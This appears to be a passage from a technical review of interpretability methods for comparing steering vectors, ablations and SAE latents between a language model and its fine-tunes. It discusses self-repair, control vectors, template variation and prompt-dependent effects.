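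Strengths are easier to compare across models when expressed as ratios. Pinto found that, for one behaviour, the agent needed about 62% of the strength that worked in chat in both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B, even though the midpoint moved by 886 units in Gemma and 12 in Qwen. The usual correction when comparing models is to divide by the typical length of the activations. This won't remove every difference, since Pinto found that activation length didn't explain the shifts between chat and agent settings.

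### Compensation after an ablation

Ablating a direction may have little effect because later components make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, including in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. When the researchers replaced a head's output, the score of the correct next token often fell by less than the head's direct contribution to it, although compensation was incomplete.

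Ablation can understate a direction's direct effect when later layers compensate for the loss. Suppose a direction directly adds 2 to a token's score in both the source and the target, but later layers compensate for 0.2 of the loss in the source and 1.4 in the target. Ablating the direction then lowers the score by 1.8 in the source and by 0.6 in the target, so it can seem to have lost most of its role even though its direct effect is the same. Researchers can measure the direct effect alone by holding the later components at their normal outputs during the ablation. This leaves out any real influence that passes through those components, so it supplements the ordinary ablation and can't replace it.

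Both studies disabled whole heads or layers, which may cause more compensation than removing one direction does. Steering, which adds the direction instead of removing it, is a useful second test, though later layers could counteract that too.

Multiplying a direction by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes can also mislead. Some of Nadaf's function vectors steered models to over 90% accuracy, yet the 50 tokens they promoted most by this measure were largely meaningless fragments. The vectors' effect depended on the layers between the intervention and the output.

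### Random vectors that the model ignores

A transferred direction should have a larger effect than a control vector of the same length. A uniformly random vector may be too weak a control, because later layers barely respond to most of it. Lee and Heimersheim raised the same objection to comparing SAE errors with random ones.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, chose a different control for this reason. They had taught small models false facts and computed the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on unrelated text. To test whether this difference mattered, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along it with the original model's value:

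$$\tilde h = P\,h_{orig} + (I-P)\,h_{tuned}$$

where $P$ projects onto the difference vector. The fine-tuned model then predicted its training documents less well. As controls, they used 64 differences between activations at randomly chosen token positions. Such differences probably lie among the directions the model uses, because the model itself produced both activations. These controls had effects close to zero in the Qwen and Llama models, and ordinary random vectors had even smaller ones.

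In Gemma 3 1B, the controls had noticeable effects too. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved this model's activations so far that replacing almost any part of them with the original model's values caused damage. The chosen direction still had a much larger effect than the controls on the fine-tuning documents, but not on ordinary text. Without the stronger controls, one could have mistaken general damage for an effect specific to the chosen direction.

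### How much effects vary within one model

Similar directions in a single model can have very different effects, so a difference in effect between two models means little unless it is larger than the variation within one model. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each task, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "What is the antonym of hot?", computed a separate function vector from each, and tested each vector on prompts that used the other seven templates. When the vectors from two templates had a cosine similarity above 0.80, accuracy after transfer was still below 0.40 in 34.9% of cases for the instruction-tuned Gemma and in up to 77.6% for the Mistral base model.

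These rates exaggerate how often similar vectors do different things, because the limit of 0.40 doesn't depend on how well a vector worked on its own template. In the Llama base model, steering with the object-colour vectors gave the right answer 35.7% of the time on their own templates and 36.5% on others. Accuracy didn't fall in transfer, but a typical case still counts as a failure. Each model also had thousands of cases but only 672 ordered pairs of templates, so the same pair evidently appears at many layers, some of which may be poor places to steer.

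Most of the failures seem to come from vectors that were weak from the start. A vector's accuracy on its own template correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on the others. After Nadaf controlled for the task, the cosine between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% more of the variance in transfer accuracy. A high cosine is therefore poor evidence that steering will work, even when the source and target are the same model.

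In the Llama base model, the vector for opposites reached 92% accuracy with one template and only 10% with another. If a researcher tested the base model with one template and its fine-tune with a different one, the templates alone could produce a 50-point gap.

A low cosine isn't good evidence of a changed role, either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2026) trained vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat with seven types of prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well overall. Their effects also varied across test questions, and some questions moved in the opposite direction from the average. The average effect may therefore differ between two sets of questions even if the model hasn't changed.

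Two studies give apparently conflicting evidence on whether a geometric measure could replace steering tests. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated well along the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. These findings may be compatible, because the second study measured separation by the size of the difference between the examples, which ignores how widely each group spreads. It also scored how much of a trait the model showed after steering, not how much the trait had changed, so a trait the model already showed would have scored well.

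Individual latents can be even less reliable. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that start a translation in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They found 22 candidates that were consistently active across four combinations of languages, such as Chinese to Japanese with instructions in English. They doubled each latent's activation or set it to zero and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score. Only one latent had the expected effect. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects.

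The same procedure in Gemma 3 4B again found 22 latents, and Nguyen and colleagues again count only one as having the expected effect. But in their results, six others also raised the score when doubled and lowered it when removed in all four settings, though by less. Removing another latent lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, although doubling it also lowered the score. So only one of the 22 latents had a strong effect in the expected direction, but more had some causal role.

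If 21 of 22 latents fail this test in the source model, a failure by one of them in a fine-tune is no evidence that its role changed. The latent must first pass in the source model. A fair comparison then requires recomputing the direction from several templates or samples in the source model, running every version on the same prompts in both models, and checking whether the difference between the models is larger than the differences among the versions.

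### Effects that change with the prompt

The idea of a direction's causal role can itself be too simple. Zeroing a latent always changes the activation along the same decoder direction, but what the later layers do with the change depends on the rest of the prompt. Hoang and colleagues measured this in Gemma 2 2B by removing one latent at layer 12 in up to 64 prompts. For each prompt they recorded $\Delta_i$, the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. Their measure of consistency is the average cosine between these changes:

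$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_k}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_k\|}$$

It is 1 if removing the latent always pushes the scores in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

They looked at latents involved in operations like copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule given there. They selected 239 such latents across four tasks and three SAEs, counting a latent again if it recurred in another task. Only three had effects that lay mostly along one direction. Another three had effects within a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of these patterns. It makes sense that a copying latent's effects would not lie along one direction, because a latent that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to make different tokens more likely.

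Hoang and colleagues studied latents that help determine a fact, namely which country a city is in, and kept those with enough measurable effects. In the three SAEs, effects lay along a single direction for only 5 of 7,715 latents, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750. Effects confined to a few dimensions were more common, occurring in roughly 14 to 36% of latents.

These counts probably make the effects look more erratic than they are. The method scales every change to length 1, so a tiny, noisy effect counts as much as a large one. It also includes the scores of all tokens, most of which have almost no chance of appearing next. Weighting tokens by their probability, as the KL divergence does, might show that the changes that affect the output are more consistent. The results also come from one layer of one fairly small model.

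Because of this variation, averages over prompts can be misleading in tests of transfer. If a copying latent raises "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next, its average effect on any token may be small in both models, whether or not they use it the same way. A better test compares the two models' changes $\Delta_i$ on the same prompt. If these agree closely while changes on different prompts don't, the latent has kept a role that depends on context. Hoang and colleagues didn't compare two models, but their measurements could be repeated in a base model and its fine-tune.
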